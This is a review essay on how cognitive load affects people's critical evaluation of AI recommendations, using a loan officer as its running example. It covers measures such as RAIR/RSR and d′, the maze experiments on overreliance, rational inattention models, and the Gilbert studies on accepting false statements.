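# How cognitive load affects people's critical evaluation of AI-assisted decisions

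## What cognitive load and critical evaluation are, and how each is measured

Cognitive load is the demand that a task and its surroundings place on a person's working memory at a given moment. It matters for AI-assisted decisions because an AI system usually makes a recommendation that a person then accepts or rejects. For example, a loan officer may have forty files to review, each opening with a recommendation to approve or decline, followed by payslips, bank statements and credit history. She can read the documents and form her own view, or glance at the recommendation and click. Meanwhile, the phone rings, a colleague asks about yesterday's case, and one of the statements has a layout she has never seen. There are both legal and ethical reasons for her to oversee these decisions. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) points to the European AI Act, which calls for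 human oversight of high-stakes uses. How effective that oversight is depends partly on how much attention she has left for the thirty-first file. An applicant who is refused also has to judge whether the decision was fair.

### Working memory and the kinds of load

Working memory is the small store in which a person holds and manipulates information while thinking. In 1956, the psychologist George Miller estimated the span of immediate memory at about seven items. Nelson Cowan's 2001 review lowered the estimate to about four for people who cannot rehearse or group the items. Grouping lets people hold much more information. An experienced loan officer can remember a steady salary, one missed payment and modest debts as a single familiar pattern, while a trainee has to remember three separate facts.

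John Sweller, an educational psychologist, built cognitive load theory on this limit from 1988 onwards, at first to explain why students can solve many problems but learn little from them. The theory sorts load by its source. Intrinsic load comes from the difficulty of the task itself, mainly from the number of elements a person has to consider together. Deciding whether someone with two part-time jobs and a variable-rate mortgage can afford another loan imposes intrinsic load because the parts cannot be judged separately. Extraneous load comes from how information is presented. If income is on one screen and debts are on another, the officer has to remember figures as she switches between them.

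In 1998 Sweller, Jeroen van Merriënboer and Fred Paas added germane load, the effort that goes into learning itself. But people learn material by dealing with it, so germane load largely overlaps with intrinsic load. Critics also complained that the third category could explain any result after the fact, because extra effort could be called germane if it helped and extraneous if it hurt. Slava Kalyuga argued in 2011 that two kinds of load are enough. Sweller's own later accounts treat germane load as the working memory a person devotes to intrinsic load, so it no longer adds to the total. The two-part version is enough for studying AI advice. It lets us ask how much of the officer's effort goes to the applicant's finances and how much to the screen, including the AI's output. The theory is now used well beyond the classroom. *Overloaded minds and machines* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026),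 which Paas co-wrote, presents a cognitive load framework for people working with AI.

Studies often treat load, task difficulty, time pressure and fatigue as one thing. They come apart easily:

- Difficulty belongs to the file. A self-employed applicant with three years of uneven accounts is hard to assess on a quiet morning too.
- Time pressure is a shortage of minutes. An officer with ninety seconds per file may have plenty of working memory free and simply never reach the bank statements.
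- Fatigue builds up over hours and outlasts the work that caused it, whereas load can vanish the moment a phone call ends.

Cognitive load, time pressure, multitasking and fatigue are easy to confuse because each can bring on the others. A hard file raises load, a deadline makes people multitask, and a day of multitasking tires them. But they have different remedies. More time helps an officer who never got to the evidence, but it may do little for one who loses track of the evidence on a badly arranged screen. So if people accept more wrong advice when an experiment shortens their deadline, the result shows an effect of the deadline, and attributing that effect to working memory requires further evidence.

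### Measuring load

The easiest way to measure cognitive load is to ask people to rate it. The widely used NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), which Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988, has six scales: mental demand, physical demand, temporal demand, effort, performance and frustration. Many researchers average the six ratings, but this combines mental demand with time pressure and frustration, which a study of load needs to keep separate. The mental demand scale, reported by itself, is more useful here.

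Paas's 1992 scale is a single item on which people rate the mental effort they invested, from one to nine. It takes seconds to complete, so it can be used after every decision. Its weakness is that the effort people invest can differ from the effort a task demands. Someone who gives up on the hardest case of the day may truthfully report low effort. People also interpret the numbers on any rating scale differently, so one person may give a five to the same effort that another rates a seven.

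Performance on a second task is a less subjective measure of cognitive load. People press a key whenever they hear a tone while doing their main task, and slower presses suggest that they have less spare capacity. But the tone task itself adds load. People also choose which task to prioritise, so they can be slow to press because they are favouring the main task, even if they have capacity to spare.

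Physiological signals can be measured without asking the person anything. Pupils widen as people hold more in mind, as Daniel Kahneman and Jackson Beatty showed with strings of digits in 1966. But pupils respond far more strongly to light, and adding an AI panel to a screen changes its brightness, which can distort the measurement. In an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of electrical activity at the scalp, slow theta waves over the front of the head tend to strengthen under load, while alpha waves towards the back weaken. Blinks and jaw muscles contaminate the recording, and drowsiness also changes the alpha waves. Wearing electrodes is impractical in most everyday work, such as reviewing loan applications.

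In the eye-tracking study *Eyes Can't Always Tell*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 54 people judge whether factual claims were true, with supporting evidence on the screen. Each person did twelve trials, four without AI advice, four with right advice and four with wrong advice. On a seven-point scale, rated load averaged 3.56 without advice, 3.18 with right advice and 3.38 with wrong advice. People also made fewer fixations on the evidence with right advice than without advice.

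Sun and colleagues then trained models to predict from eye data alone whether a trial had a high or low load rating, and tested them on people whose data was not used in training. The best model reached an accuracy of about 0.66, only slightly above the 0.62 of a model that separated high from low trials no better than chance (an AUC of 0.51, where 0.5 is guessing). That model presumably scored 0.62 because high ratings were more common. A questionnaire on demographics, AI experience and trust in technology yielded 0.64 to 0.68 without any eye data, and combining it with gaze data raised accuracy to 0.73. Load ratings therefore seem to depend in good part on the person giving them. Gaze is also hard to interpret on a single trial, because a long look at the evidence may result from a difficult claim, the effort of reading the advice, or a conflict between the two.

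In those ratings, wrong advice felt more effortful than right advice, but accuracy did not differ significantly between the conditions (0.78 without advice, 0.77 with right advice, 0.82 with wrong). Most likely, people noticed something was off and worked harder. If so, the load came from evaluating the advice well. A rating taken after the decision therefore can't show whether load hindered people's checking or resulted from it.

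### Creating load

To find out how cognitive load affects judgement, researchers have to impose it themselves. In the standard approach, called the second-task method, they give some people another task to do at the same time and compare them with people who have no second task or only an easy one.

The simplest way to add load is to have participants memorise a string of digits, such as seven, make their decision, and then recall the string, while a comparison group holds one or two digits. This is easy to run and fits around almost any decision. But people can stop trying to remember the digits, so researchers need to check the recall scores, and silent rehearsal occupies verbal memory more than visual memory. An n-back task is harder to neglect. People follow a stream of letters and respond whenever the current letter matches the one n steps back, which forces them to update memory continuously.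 However, the task takes practice and doesn't resemble a loan officer's work. Watching a gauge or answering messages is closer to real work, but it draws people's eyes away from the file, so they lose viewing time as well as working memory.

Cognitive load can tax people without causing more errors. In experiments that Alan Baddeley described in *Working Memory* (1986), people checked simple statements about the order of two letters while repeating up to eight digits. They slowed down as the number of digits increased, but their error rate stayed near 5 per cent. People without a time limit can compensate for load by taking longer. A study that records only accuracy would then find no effect, though adding a deadline might reveal a large one.

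### Two ways to misjudge advice

Critical evaluation means judging AI advice or decisions on their merits. It can fail through overreliance, which is accepting wrong advice, or underreliance, which is rejecting correct advice. Some overreliance comes from automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated aid instead of checking the available evidence. If the system is good, a person with this bias will still get most decisions right, so the bias may go unnoticed for a long time.

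Counting either error requires knowing the right answer. A bank, for example, learns which approved loans go bad, but not whether the people it refused would have repaid. Experiments avoid this problem by using tasks with known answers, such as spotting fake hotel reviews. They also rely heavily on people who do not do the job for a living. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies, 20 of which used novices. Only five recorded mental demand or task load, so most of this literature provides little evidence on whether load matters.

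Suppose the officer approves a loan after the system has rightly recommended approval. She may have weighed the advice, or she may have thought so all along. To separate the two, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, asked people to decide twice, before the advice and after it, and counted only the cases where the first decision and the advice disagreed. That yields two measures:

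**Relative AI-reliance (RAIR)** = cases where the person was wrong at first, the advice was right, and the person switched to it ÷ all cases where the person was wrong at first and the advice was right

**Relative self-reliance (RSR)** = cases where the person was right at first, the advice was wrong, and the person held firm ÷ all cases where the person was right at first and the advice was wrong

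RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and a perfect judge of advice scores 1 on both. Both measures are needed because someone who ignores the system entirely has an RSR of 1 and a RAIR of 0, and someone who always follows its advice has the reverse.

Suppose the system is right on 80 of 100 files and wrong on 20. The officer's first decision is wrong on 15 of the 80, and she switches to the system's answer on 6 of them, so her RAIR is 6/15, or 0.40. Her first decision is right on 15 of the 20, and she keeps it on 12, so her RSR is 12/15, or 0.80. On the other 5 files the system gets wrong, she makes the same mistake, and it goes uncorrected.

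Her behaviour can give three different overreliance rates, depending on which cases are counted. She ended up agreeing with 8 of the 20 pieces of wrong advice, or 40 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues leave out cases where the person had already made the same mistake as the AI, which gives 3 in 15, or 20 per cent. The appendix to Raees and Papangelis's review divides by every case of initial disagreement, which gives 3 in 30, or 10 per cent. Comparing overreliance figures across studies therefore requires checking the denominator first.

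The two-step procedure may improve the behaviour it is meant to measure, because asking people to decide before they see the advice makes them think first. Designers use the same technique, called cognitive forcing, to reduce overreliance. The procedure's two measures also differ in difficulty, since people have to change their minds to achieve a good RAIR but only have to keep their first decision to achieve a good RSR. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, a disease-screening experiment with 46 people, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) suspected that people avoid switching because it takes more effort. If so, someone under cognitive load could have a high RSR just because they avoided that effort.

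### Why acceptance rates mislead

Signal detection theory deals with this by splitting behaviour into two parts, how well a person tells right advice from wrong and how willing the person is to accept advice of any kind. Berger and colleagues apply it to AI advice as follows. Let H be the share of right advice that a person accepts (the hit rate) and F the share of wrong advice that the person accepts (the false alarm rate). Then

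d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

where z turns a proportion into a position on the normal curve, in standard deviations from the middle. The theory pictures two overlapping bell curves, and d′ is the distance between their centres, as *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) sets out for people who use decision aids. A d′ of zero means that the person accepts right and wrong advice equally often. The other number, c, is the bias: below zero the person leans towards accepting, above zero towards rejecting.

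The figures in this table are invented for illustration. They are based on a system that is right on 80 files in 100 and an officer who can only approve or decline. For simplicity, they cover all advice, including advice the officer agreed with anyway.

| Officer | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | d′ | c | Recommendations accepted, of 100 | Files decided correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
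| No extra load | 90% | 30% | 1.8 | −0.4 | 78 | 86 |
| Under load, more willing to accept | 95% | 45% | 1.8 | −0.8 | 85 | 87 |
| Under load, discriminates less well | 90% | 50% | 1.3 | −0.6 | 82 | 82 |
| Under load, discriminates much less well | 90% | 65% | 0.9 | −0.8 | 85 | 79 |

Two of the officers under cognitive load accept 85 of every 100 recommendations. One can still tell good advice from bad as well as she could without the load, but is more willing to accept any recommendation. The other has lost half her ability to tell them apart. A study that reported only the acceptance rate would miss this difference.

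The officer who became more willing to accept advice now decides slightly more files correctly, even though her overreliance rose from 30 to 45 per cent, because right advice is four times as common as wrong. The bank may not be better off, however, if a bad loan costs it far more than a lost customer. Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, complain that researchers often conflate these two things, how people rely on advice and how good their decisions are.

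The same arithmetic changes how some published results should be read. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment, 200 people judged hotel reviews with help from a simple text classifier whose advice was wrong half the time by design. In the group that got advice without explanations, RAIR was about 30 per cent and RSR about 72 per cent. Schemmer and colleagues took the high RSR as a sign that participants could recognise wrong advice. But these figures mean that people switched to the classifier's answer about 28 per cent of the time when it was wrong and about 30 per cent of the time when it was right. That puts d′ close to zero. Participants mostly kept their own answers, with hardly any sign that they could tell right advice from wrong.

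Berger and colleagues found somewhat better discrimination when they pooled ten datasets from 2019 to 2024, with more than 41,000 judgements about subjects from skin cancer to deepfakes. When people initially disagreed with the AI, they adopted right advice in 34 per cent of cases and wrong advice in 20 per cent. These rates give a d′ of roughly 0.4 and a c of about 0.6, so people were poor at telling good advice from bad and reluctant to take either. This d′ is lower than any in the table partly because it excludes cases where the person and the AI initially agreed.

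An intervention meant to improve how people evaluate advice can change only their willingness to follow it. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But they made no measurable difference to how well people separated right advice from wrong, and participants overrode wrong advice in 40.0 per cent of cases without explanations and 37.7 per cent with them.

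d′ is an imperfect measure, partly because it requires a fair number of wrong recommendations and experiments supply few. Schemmer and colleagues showed each person eight wrong recommendations, and because first decisions were right a little over half the time, only four or five per person could be used to compute RSR. If a person accepts all the right advice or none of the wrong advice, d′ is not finite until the analyst applies a correction. A study that finds no change in d′ under load may therefore have been too small to detect one. d′ also measures success rather than diligence, so an officer who checks carefully but knows little about self-employment will still score badly on files that involve it.

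### The person who decides and the person affected

All these measures apply to the officer. She has the file and sees the recommendation, and each piece of advice has, at least in principle, a right response. The applicant usually sees only the outcome and perhaps a paragraph of reasons. He has money at stake, and he reads the letter between other tasks. He evaluates the decision, and mostly whether it was fair.

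Judgments of fairness have no agreed correct answers, so researchers can't compute d′ for them. They rely instead on ratings, including ratings of procedural fairness, which is how fairly the decision was reached. They can vary the procedure and see whether the ratings change. If some loan applicants could correct a mistake in their records and others could not, a person who is evaluating the procedure should rate the two cases differently. If an applicant's ratings depend only on whether he got the loan, which researchers call outcome favourability, he is probably not evaluating the procedure. The effect of load could then appear as a smaller difference between ratings of good and bad procedures, even if the average rating stays the same.

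## Why people check less when checking takes more effort

A loan officer who accepts an AI's recommendation without opening the bank statements may be making a sensible choice. If the system is usually right, the statements will usually confirm its recommendation, and she has other uses for her attention. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that much overreliance is a choice of this kind. People weigh the effort of checking against what they might gain from it, often without being aware of it, and go along with the AI when checking doesn't seem worthwhile. If so, overreliance should change when checking gets easier or mistakes become more serious. It should stay about the same if it is instead a fixed bias in how people treat machines.

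### Experiments with mazes

Earlier experiments mostly found that people accept just as much wrong advice when it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos and colleagues suspected that in those experiments, checking the explanation took about as much work as doing the task. In one, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the explanation listed the calories in each ingredient. To check it, people still had to estimate the calories in every ingredient and add them up, so the explanation gave them no new reason to check.

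Vasconcelos and colleagues used mazes to vary the two kinds of effort separately. Participants had to say which of four exits the path from the start led to. The mazes were 10 by 10, 25 by 25 or 50 by 50 squares. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80 per cent of the time, close to the 83.5 per cent that people managed alone in pilot tests. Some participants saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who followed the line closely could catch the mistake. Participants practised with feedback, then did 30 mazes without it, six of them with wrong suggestions. Those with the largest mazes did half as many.

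In the first study, with 340 people, participants who had only the AI's suggestions accepted more wrong ones on medium mazes than on small ones. The highlighted route reduced overreliance on the largest mazes but made no clear difference on small or medium ones. The reduction was 1.74 on the largest mazes (95 per cent credible interval 0.89 to 2.76) and 0.92 on medium mazes (−0.31 to 2.08, which includes zero). These figures are coefficients from a Bayesian model, not percentages. Vasconcelos and colleagues had predicted a reduction on medium mazes too, but mazes had to be harder than they expected before the highlighted route clearly reduced overreliance.

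In a follow-up study, 170 new people got the same kind of route as written directions ("left, up, right"), which they had to trace square by square. They accepted more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route, by 1.63 on both medium and large mazes. They accepted about as many as people who got no explanation. In cognitive load theory, the written directions added extraneous load. The comparison is weaker because the people with highlighted routes came from the first study, so the two groups were not drawn at random from one pool.

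In a small exploratory study, the route turned blue from the point where it crossed a wall, which was meant to make mistakes impossible to miss. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion. But the blue line showed them where the mistake was, and a system that could detect its own mistakes could avoid making them.

These results may also reflect people who try hard to check the route through a large maze, fail, and accept the wrong exit. The overreliance rate doesn't distinguish them from people who skip the check. In the fourth study, 114 people worked on large mazes, earning one cent per correct answer in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They accepted fewer wrong suggestions when they could earn more (a difference of 0.93, with an interval from 0.41 to 1.46). The higher pay didn't make the mazes easier, so at least some of the overreliance at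 one cent was probably due to a lack of effort.

In the last study, people valued explanations most when the explanations saved them the most work. The 76 participants chose between doing a maze with only the AI's suggestion for 100 credits and doing it with an explanation for fewer credits. The lower payment changed after each choice until it settled. People gave up about 17 credits more for the highlighted route on medium mazes than on small ones, and about 19 more for the highlighted route than for written directions.

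It is uncertain how far this applies to a bank. Participants could tell whether the AI's suggestion was right by following the highlighted route to the exit. But a loan officer who is told that a system gave most weight to income and length of employment still has to open the statements to check its recommendation. The participants were also online workers paid about four dollars to solve puzzles, and their mistakes harmed nobody. All the load came from the maze and the explanation, so the experiments provide no direct evidence about load from other work, such as answering phone calls.

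### Putting a price on information

The maze experiments show that people respond to costs, but not how much checking a given cost should discourage. Rational inattention, a theory from economics, gives a way to calculate this. It assumes that people can't process all the available information but can choose what to attend to, as Maćkowiak, Matějka and Wiederholt (2021), in *Rational Inattention*, put it in their review. Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt (2024), in *Human and Machine*, apply the theory to people who receive predictions from a machine. In their model, a person pays for information in mental effort:

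cost of checking = λ × mutual information

Mutual information is the average amount by which a check reduces the person's uncertainty. If she believes with probability q that the advice is right, her uncertainty is the entropy

H(q) = −q ln q − (1 − q) ln(1 − q)

which is highest at q = 0.5 and zero when she is certain. The price of each unit of information is λ (lambda), measured on the same scale as the reward for a correct decision. A thorough check therefore costs more than a glance, and everything costs more when λ is high.

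This example applies the general model to the loan officer, using invented numbers. She can accept or reject the recommendation, and rejecting a wrong one counts as a correct choice. She scores 1 for a correct choice and 0 for a wrong one. Before checking, she believes the recommendation is right with probability μ.

Let p be the overall share of recommendations she accepts, and let x = e^(1/λ), so that x is large when information is cheap. A theorem that Filip Matějka and Alisdair McKay published in 2015, on which Boyacı and colleagues base their proofs, gives her best pattern of choices:

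P(accept, if the advice is right) = px / (px + 1 − p)

P(accept, if the advice is wrong) = p / (p + (1 − p)x)

Whether the advice is right or wrong, a person starts from their general odds of accepting advice, p to 1 − p. Checking multiplies those odds by x when the advice is right and divides them by x when it is wrong.

Her overall acceptance rate also has to match these two probabilities, weighted by how often each case occurs:

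p = μ × px / (px + 1 − p) + (1 − μ) × p / (p + (1 − p)x)

Solving for p gives

p = [μ(1 + x) − 1] / (x − 1)

The formula reaches 1, the largest possible share, when μ(1 + x) − 1 = x − 1, that is, when μ = x/(1 + x). If her belief in the system is at least that high, she does best to accept everything without checking.

Suppose μ = 0.8. At λ = 0.5, x is e², or 7.39, and the threshold is 7.39/8.39, or 0.88. Her belief of 0.8 is below the threshold, so she checks. The formula gives p = 0.894, and putting this into the expression for wrong advice gives 0.894 / (0.894 + 0.106 × 7.39), or about 53 per cent. At λ = 1 the threshold falls to 0.73, which is below her belief, so she stops checking.

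| λ | Threshold for not checking | Wrong advice accepted | Right advice accepted | Correct decisions | Effort spent per file |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | above 0.99 | under 0.1% | almost 100% | almost 100% | 0.05 |
| 0.25 | 0.98 | 7% | over 99% | 98% | 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 53% | 98% | 88% | 0.07 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 100% | 100% | 80% | 0 |

Doubling λ from 0.25 to 0.5 raises overreliance from 7 to 53 per cent, but doubling it from 0.1 to 0.2 would only raise it from almost nothing to about 3 per cent. If load works like this, one experiment could find a large effect and another with the same second task could find none, because its checking took less effort to begin with.

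As λ rises and each piece of information takes more effort to get, the officer's total effort on each file first increases, then decreases because she starts to give up on checking.

The model also predicts that a more accurate system may not lead to better decisions. At λ = 0.5, the officer gets 88 per cent of files right with a system that she correctly believes is right 80 per cent of the time. With one that is right 88 per cent of the time, she puts less effort into checking and accepts nearly all its mistakes, so she still gets 88 per cent right.

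### What happens when a machine joins in

Boyacı and colleagues compare how the same person decides with and without a machine. In the main version of their model, the person chooses between two possibilities, such as a doctor deciding whether a patient is ill or healthy. A negative reading from the machine rules out illness, while a positive reading makes illness more likely but doesn't confirm it. The doctor can then investigate further, which takes effort.

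They prove that the machine always raises average accuracy but can increase false positives and make the person work harder. The machine tends to increase effort when the condition is rare and λ is high. ESMT Berlin (2023), the business school where Boyacı and de Véricourt teach, gives the example of a doctor who has little time to look for a rare disease. With the machine, the doctor misdiagnoses more patients and works harder. Since overall accuracy still improves in the model, the additional misdiagnoses must be of healthy people whom the doctor declares ill.

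Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 100 of 1,000 patients are ill. The machine correctly clears 800 and flags the other 200, half of whom are ill. Effort is measured in correct diagnoses, so an effort of 30 means that avoiding the effort matters as much to the doctor as getting 30 diagnoses right.

| Doctor | Ill patients missed | Healthy patients diagnosed as ill | Correct diagnoses | Effort |
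|---|---|---|---|---|
| λ = 0.25, no machine | 16 | 2 | 982 | 59 |
| λ = 0.25, with machine | 2 | 2 | 996 | 30 |
| λ = 0.5, no machine | 100 | 0 | 900 | 0 |
| λ = 0.5, with machine | 12 | 12 | 976 | 33 |

The less constrained doctor examines everyone to some extent when she works alone, so the machine halves her effort by clearing most patients. For the more constrained doctor, examining 1,000 mostly healthy people isn't worthwhile, so she declares them all healthy. Once the machine gives her 200 people with an even chance of being ill, examining them becomes worthwhile. She makes far fewer mistakes in total, but she now puts effort into examining patients and sometimes misjudges them.

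A hospital that buys the machine to relieve its most overworked doctors could therefore give them more to think about. In this example, the extra effort is worthwhile because the doctor finds 88 ill patients she would otherwise have missed. But a manager who expected the machine to free up the doctor's time may have already given her more patients.

The claim that accuracy always improves is a theorem about an ideal decision-maker, who knows how reliable the machine is and gives its reading the right weight. Extra information can't make such a person worse off on average, since she could ignore it. Real people may fail to ignore it; for example, some of Schemmer and colleagues' participants gave up right answers for the classifier's wrong ones.

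### Treating load as a higher price

In the model, λ is the effort needed to get each unit of information. Treating cognitive load as an increase in λ requires further assumptions, which need their own evidence.

This explanation assumes that load makes information take more effort to get but doesn't change how much the officer trusts the system. But a busy officer might come to trust the system more, perhaps because she has no time to notice its mistakes, and she would then accept more advice even at the same λ. The explanation also assumes that she can still judge whether a check is worthwhile under load, although that judgement takes working memory too. She can't know exactly what is in the bank statements until she opens them, so she must decide from a rough impression of the file.

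The model also implies that higher pay can offset load. Doubling the reward for a correct decision has the same effect as halving λ, so at λ = 1 it would reduce her overreliance from 100 to 53 per cent. If load instead sets a fixed limit on how much she can take in, a bigger reward won't help. An experiment that varied both load and pay could distinguish these possibilities. The maze experiments varied pay but gave nobody a second task.

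The formula for the cost of information is also doubtful. *Experimental Tests of Rational Inattention* (Dean and Neligh, 2017) reports laboratory experiments in which people adjusted their attention to incentives broadly as the theory predicts. However, their choices did not fit cost functions based on entropy, the kind used in the calculations above. A more general family of cost functions fitted better. These results support the prediction that people check less when checking takes more effort, but they do not support specific figures such as 53 per cent.

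### When people misjudge the costs

Skipping a check is a good choice only if the person has a fair idea of how much effort checking would take. In *The efficiency-gain illusion*, Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested how well people judge this kind of effort in three preregistered studies with 2,691 participants. Participants were given simple tasks, such as adding 27 and 56, correcting a spelling mistake or summarising a short text, and could use a chatbot based on GPT-4o, a model from 2024.

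In the first study, people used the chatbot on 47 per cent of tasks, while a separate group, asked how they would prefer to do the tasks, chose AI for 33 per cent. On the easier versions, the figures were 38 and 20 per cent. Using the chatbot saved no measurable time, and people who used it reported slightly more mental effort than those who worked alone (2.11 against 1.99 on a seven-point scale). People chose whether to use it, so those who did may have found the tasks harder to begin with.

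The second study avoided this problem by randomly assigning people to work alone or with the chatbot. Another group predicted how long the tasks would take and how much effort they would need. This group expected AI to save 55.7 seconds per task, but it saved only 7.5, which was not statistically significant. On the easier versions, AI made people about 10 seconds slower.

People predicted quite accurately how long they would take alone, but they thought working with AI would take 43 seconds when it took 86. They knew how little effort the chatbot would require but overestimated the effort of working alone, predicting 2.66 when people who did the tasks reported 2.36.

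If people overestimate the effort of checking advice in the same way, they will check too little even by their own standards. In the worked example with μ = 0.8, suppose λ is really 0.5 but the officer thinks it is 0.75. She stops checking, because at this μ any λ above about 0.72 makes checking seem not worth the effort. She now accepts all the wrong advice instead of 53 per cent of it, and the number of applicants who get a wrong decision rises from 12 to 20 in every 100. But she also saves effort, so her net loss is worth only about one correct decision per 100 files, which gives her little reason to notice her mistake.

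In the third study, experience with AI seemed to make such mistakes worse. Yu and colleagues had people do two tasks either with AI or alone, then let everyone choose whether to use AI on two easy tasks. Those who had started with AI used it on 44.5 per cent of the later tasks, while those who had started alone used it on 27.7 per cent. The group that had started with AI was also less inclined to agree that working alone was faster. Doing the first tasks alone did not reduce later AI use compared with a control group that had only filled in a personality questionnaire.

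This is hard to explain as a well-informed judgment about time and effort, since the people who used AI had just had a chance to see how long it took. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that it could be inertia, and they measured it only minutes later. Participants may also have taken the instruction to use the chatbot as a sign that using it was appropriate.

These studies are about whether people turn to AI, not whether they check its advice. Anyone who entered even one prompt counted as having used the chatbot, including people who were only double-checking their own answers. Much of the lost time went into writing prompts, which took 48.7 seconds on average. The loan officer doesn't spend that time, because the recommendation is already on her screen when she opens the file. For her, accepting it really is the fastest option, and it is harder to judge how much effort a check would take. Yu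 and colleagues also compared averages across different groups, so their results can't show which individuals misjudged the time or effort involved, or whether those people used AI more.

Even so, the results weaken the case for calling overreliance reasonable. They are consistent with Vasconcelos and colleagues' account, which assumes only that people respond to the effort and benefits they perceive. Boyacı and colleagues' model assumes more, namely that the officer knows λ and chooses the best amount of checking. The maze experiments suggest that people check less when checking seems harder, but people may still check less than they would if they knew how little effort it took.

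## The shortcuts that replace evaluation under load

A loan officer who doesn't open the bank statements still has to approve or decline the loan. She can base the decision on what is already on her screen, such as the recommendation, a confidence score of 94 per cent or a paragraph of reasons. A heuristic is a simple rule for reaching a judgement from one or two of these cues without a fuller analysis. Psychologists have long argued that people rely more on heuristics under cognitive load. Most experiments on AI advice, though, show people using a heuristic without showing that load caused this.

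### Two theories of quick judgement

Dual-process theories distinguish fast, intuitive thinking, which needs little working memory, from slow, deliberate thinking, which needs a lot. In the version that Jonathan Evans calls default-interventionist, the fast answer comes first and stands unless the person corrects it through deliberate thinking. If this is right, cognitive load makes people less likely to correct the fast answer but doesn't change the answer itself. Someone whose fast answer is to agree with an AI system would then overrule the system less often when busy.

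David Melnikoff and John Bargh objected in 2018 that thinking can be fast, effortless, unconscious or unintentional without being all four. Skilled typing, for example, is effortless but intentional. Evans and Keith Stanovich had already answered similar objections in 2013 by defining deliberate thinking mainly by its need for working memory. That narrower theory still predicts that load affects thinking, but it doesn't imply that fast answers are wrong and slow ones right. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in medical diagnosis, notes that gaps in knowledge contribute to diagnostic errors about as much as cognitive biases do. Similarly, a loan officer who can't read a self-employed applicant's accounts won't catch a bad recommendation however long she thinks about it.

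The heuristic-systematic model, which Shelly Chaiken introduced in 1980 to explain persuasion, adds the idea that people stop thinking once they feel as confident as they want to be. Until then, they can weigh the arguments (systematic processing) or apply a rule such as "experts are usually right" (heuristic processing). A high confidence score might make the officer confident enough at once, but she would want to be surer about a very large loan.

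People can also rely on a shortcut and think carefully at the same time. In 1994, Chaiken and Durairaj Maheswaran had people read a description of a telephone answering machine attributed to a more or less trustworthy source. When people thought their opinion mattered little, they mostly went by the source. When they thought it mattered and the description was ambiguous, they thought harder, but their trust in the source still influenced how they interpreted the description. Similarly, the officer could read every page of an ambiguous file and still interpret it to fit the recommendation.

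In 1976, Richard Petty, Gary Wells and Timothy Brock tested distraction by having people record flashes on a screen while they listened to a message. Distraction made people agree more with weak arguments and less with strong ones. If AI advice works the same way, load should lower d′, which measures how well people tell right advice from wrong, but it might hardly change how often they accept advice overall.

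Arie Kruglanski and Erik Thompson argued in 1999 that cues and arguments are both evidence and don't differ in kind. Cues looked easier to process in persuasion experiments because researchers usually made them short and the arguments long. An AI system's confidence score and a five-page report on its performance in testing are both information about the source, but the score is much quicker to read, so a busy officer will probably use only the score.

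### Accepting first and doubting later

The best-known experiments on load and belief did not involve AI. In *Unbelieving the Unbelievable*, Gilbert, Krull and Malone (1990) told 35 students that they were learning Hopi words. The students read statements such as "A twyrin is a doctor", and in most trials the label "true" or "false" then appeared. The words were invented, so students couldn't use their own knowledge. In some trials a tone sounded three quarters of a second after the label, and the students had to press a button quickly. Later they were asked which statements were true.

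| Label | Interrupted? | Remembered correctly | Mistaken for the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | No | 55% | 22% |
| True | Yes | 58% | 17% |
| False | No | 55% | 21% |
| False | Yes | 35% | 33% |

Interruption damaged memory for false statements only. Gilbert and colleagues took this as support for Spinoza's idea that people accept a statement in the act of understanding it and need a further step to reject it. Descartes had thought that people first understand a statement and then decide whether to believe it. If so, interruption should affect true and false statements alike.

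The researchers manipulated the interruption, so the experiment can show cause and effect. But each student saw only two interrupted false statements, and the rise from 21 to 33 per cent fell just short of statistical significance (p = .067). Guessing could also explain the rise. Students who remembered a statement but not its label may have guessed "true", because people do not usually teach others false translations. Gilbert and colleagues replied that students guessed "false" more often than "true" for statements they had never seen (8 per cent against 3 per cent). However, students may guess differently about statements they remember reading.

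In *You can't not believe everything you read*, Gilbert, Tafarodi and Malone (1993) had people read crime reports and then recommend a prison sentence. The reports contained statements marked as false, some of which made the crime sound worse and some of which excused it. Some participants also had to watch for the number 5 in a stream of digits. According to Read the Sequences, a website of essays on reasoning, participants without the digit task recommended 6.03 years when the false statements excused the crime and 7.03 when they made it sound worse. Those with the task recommended 5.83 years in the first case and nearly twice as long in the second.

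Later researchers found that the effect depends on what people already know. In *You don't have to believe everything you read*, Richter, Schroeder and Wöhrmann (2008) found that people with relevant knowledge efficiently rejected false statements about the real world, even under additional load. In *Plausibility matters*, Vorms, Harris and colleagues (2022) repeated the Hopi experiment with statements that varied in plausibility. The bias towards "true" did not hold for implausible statements, which people seemed to treat as false from the start.

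An experienced loan officer should therefore be able to reject an absurd recommendation even with the phone ringing. She is more vulnerable to plausible claims she knows nothing about, such as a note that the applicant's employer is in a shrinking industry. She also has a harder job than Gilbert's students, because nobody tells her which recommendations are wrong.

### Treating the AI's answer as the default

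The simplest shortcut is to accept whatever the AI recommends unless something looks wrong. People who use it rely only on the fact that there is a recommendation, and it fails when a wrong recommendation looks right.

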